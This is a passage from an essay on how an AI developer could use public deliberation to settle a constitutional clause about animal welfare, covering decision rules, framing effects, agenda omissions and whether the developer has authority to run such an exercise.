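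With the second invented result, the developer could quote 61% if it wanted the clause and 44% if it didn't. Stirling concedes that plural advice is not immune to manipulation, but argues that it makes political pressure more visible. Whether it does depends on people reading past the headline. The two organisations behind the survey on animal communication published its results openly but emphasised different figures.

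The developer can remove much of this freedom by announcing beforehand how it will respond to each pattern of results. The table shows how four such rules would treat the two invented cases.

| Rule announced before the vote | 72% and 81% | 44% and 61% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add the clause if every briefing produces a majority | Add | Leave out |
| Add it if any briefing produces a majority | Add | Add |
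| Add it if average support is above 50% | Add | Add |
| Add it if every briefing produces a majority, leave it out if none does, and otherwise let new groups hear both witnesses | Add | Hold another round |

All four rules give the same answer in the first case, so the developer can act on it without much argument. In the second case, the outcome depends on the rule. The rule that requires a majority under every briefing favours whatever the constitution already contains, even though it sounds the most cautious. Under that rule, the public's answer would depend on what the developer had written years earlier. If the clause were already there and the vote were on removing it, the clause would stay even if people held the same opinions, because only the farmer's audience would want it removed.

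A developer that expects a split can steer the outcome by picking the rule that favors the result it wants. This would be harder if it had to use one rule for every subject in the exercise, from animals to political persuasion, because a rule that helped it on one clause might hurt it on another. The fourth rule has the advantage of collecting more evidence when groups disagree, but it costs more and needs a tie-breaker in case the new groups also disagree.

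The value of that extra round depends partly on whether the decision is reversible, a consideration Stirling raises. If the model recommends too many or too few meatless dishes, the developer can change the clause in the next version with little lost. A poultry shed may stand for decades, so if the model gives hens' welfare too little weight, thousands of birds will live with the result, and if it gives it too much, a farmer will keep paying for the extra space. The developer could reasonably settle the clause on menus provisionally and spend its money on another round about sheds.

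### When the verdict flips

The second result supports the emptiness version of the objection less than it seems to. Critics who hold that version will argue that because the answer changed with the witness, there was no public view for the witness to distort. But the gap between the two groups shows only the net change, so the share of people whose answer depended on the briefing could be anything from 17% to 95%.

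It also matters what changed people's minds. Deliberation is supposed to make opinions respond to relevant information, so it has worked if people learn from the scientist that hens feel pain from broken bones and become more willing to support the clause. If people gave exactly the same answer whatever they learned, there would be reason to doubt that they had deliberated. But if support changes only because one ballot asks people to mark the beings that count and another asks them to strike out the ones that don't, nobody has gained a reason to change their view.

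One way to distinguish the effects of information from those of presentation is to imagine showing a participant both versions and pointing out the difference. Someone who changed sides because of the evidence on pain could cite that evidence as a reason, but few people would defend their answer by citing the form's instruction to strike things out. Design sensitivity should therefore count against a result when it comes from wording, order or layout, whereas sensitivity to information mostly shows that some participants lacked something relevant.

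The invented briefings fall between these cases. Everything the farmer and the scientist say may be true, but each leaves out most of what the other considers important. Political theorists such as Calvert and Warren distinguish framing meant to persuade, which favours one approach to an issue, from framing meant to help people deliberate, which sets out several approaches for them to weigh. Barisione adds that balanced arguments are not enough if they all share one frame. If the organisers ask how much extra to spend on a shed for the hens' comfort, a generous speaker and a stingy one would disagree about the amount, but both would treat that comfort as an expense. Barisione recommends counterframes, which here could start from what a hen needs or from a user's right to get a plan without a lecture, and letting participants reframe the issue themselves.

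In the invented exercise, the developer can find out how much of the 17-point gap came from partial information by letting each half hear the other witness and then asking again, as the organisers of the Finnish deliberation about COVID-19 restrictions did. If support in the two halves moved to 57% and 58%, the developer could say that a majority favoured the clause after hearing both witnesses, and the emptiness charge would be much weaker in this case. If support stayed at 44% and 61%, or the two halves swapped figures, the answer would depend on which witness people heard first or last. Since that order is no reason for a rule about hens, the developer would have no public verdict to report.

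Some design choices are hard to sort this way, such as the animal photographs in Vrla's survey. A photograph of a crowded shed conveys facts that a written description might miss, but it also provokes sympathy that a photograph of a farmer's unpaid bills might cancel. Asking participants afterwards whether they learned anything new from the photograph would help a little, though people are not very good at knowing what persuaded them.

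### Leaving hens out is also a choice

Critics often raise the steering objection against things a convener adds, such as a seed statement about animals or a person who speaks for future generations. The symmetry argument is that leaving them out is also a design choice. Barisione's definition of a frame supports this argument, because a frame determines both what an issue concerns and what it does not. None of the 21 seed statements in Collective Constitutional AI mentioned animals. If adding one would have been steering, then choosing 21 statements about other things seems to have been steering too.

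Recruiting a representative group doesn't solve the problem. The political theorists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer have suggested that deliberations should represent discourses, meaning ways of understanding an issue, as well as people. But 50 people chosen by lottery to match the census may include nobody who thinks about hens when the subject is a chatbot, so somebody still has to decide whether to bring up hens.

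The argument shows only that including a subject and omitting it both need a defence. It doesn't justify whichever correction the convener prefers. A developer whose staff care about animals could add hens, call this a repair to a biased agenda, and leave out people who will be born in 2090, fetuses, rivers and AI systems, each of which somebody considers neglected. The argument also doesn't settle how to include a subject. At most, it supports raising the subject with participants, which one neutral seed statement can do. A developer that supplied five seed statements, a sympathetic witness and a person speaking as a hen would need to justify each separately.

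Raising a subject that participants don't care about takes a few minutes of their time before they vote the clause down, but leaving out one they would have cared about denies them the chance to vote for it. This favours raising a neglected subject when in doubt, though only up to a point, because an agenda has limited room and every addition displaces something. Participants may also take an item's presence as a hint that the organisers think it important.

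A developer could reduce the suspicion of favouritism by writing a general rule before anyone draws up the agenda. For example, the rule could give one neutral agenda item to every group or kind of being that the model is likely to affect seriously and that cannot ask for an item itself. Hens and people alive in 2090 would probably qualify, but shareholders would not, because they can ask for themselves. People would disagree about rivers, because it is disputed whether anything can matter to a river, and a critic could object that the rule's author wrote it to include hens. The developer could still show what difference the rule made by running some groups without the extra items and publishing both sets of results.

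### Who gave the developer the right to ask

None of these measures answers the authority version of the objection. Even if the developer published every briefing, let opponents write half of them and followed a rule it had announced a year earlier, it would still be a company that had given itself the power to decide how its model treats animals. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026), Austin objects that a handful of executives and officials make high-stakes decisions with no political accountability, and argues that any better arrangement must be representative, transparent and accountable. A sensitivity report contributes to transparency, but it doesn't make participants more representative or give them a remedy if the developer ignores what they decided.

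Reporting sensitivity could even help the developer resist demands for accountability. Barisione observes that institutions often use deliberation to gain legitimacy for decisions they have, in effect, already made. A careful statistical appendix could make such a decision look even more respectable.

In a September 2026 piece, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, arrive at the proposal for an independent assembly from a different problem, the race to build the most powerful AI systems. They compare the race to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, and any hunter who doubts the others will chase a hare instead. Developers and governments might all prefer to slow down together, but each needs assurance that its rivals will do so too. According to Landemore and Tang, this requires verification and a witness whom every side finds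 credible. Anthropic and OpenAI had just pledged to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. Landemore and Tang reply that evaluators cannot reassure a rival if the companies engage them and define the risk thresholds they apply.

An analyst of public input who works for the developer and compares alternatives the developer selected is in much the same position as those evaluators, however honest the analysis. An assembly independent of AI companies and national governments could set its own question, choose the alternatives and decide what counts as a majority. Such an assembly would be a much better reply to the authority objection than any report the developer could publish about its own exercise.

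An independent assembly would still face the other versions of the objection. Its staff would have to pick witnesses and write briefings, and they might share a blind spot about hens, so the assembly would need its own sensitivity tests. Its funder would also have opinions, even if it were a foundation or university. Independence might not make the public trust the assembly, either. In the Finnish experiment, telling people that university researchers, and not the ministry alone, had organised the jury made no detectable difference to overall trust, although most Finns trust universities.

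Landemore and Tang are also considering a different decision, the pace of AI development, which affects everyone and may justify a global assembly. Few people would convene one over a clause about poultry sheds. For a clause like that, the developer could let an outside body control the question, the choice of briefings and the decision rule, and promise publicly to adopt the result or explain in writing why it won't. The developer could still break that promise unless a contract or law prevented it.
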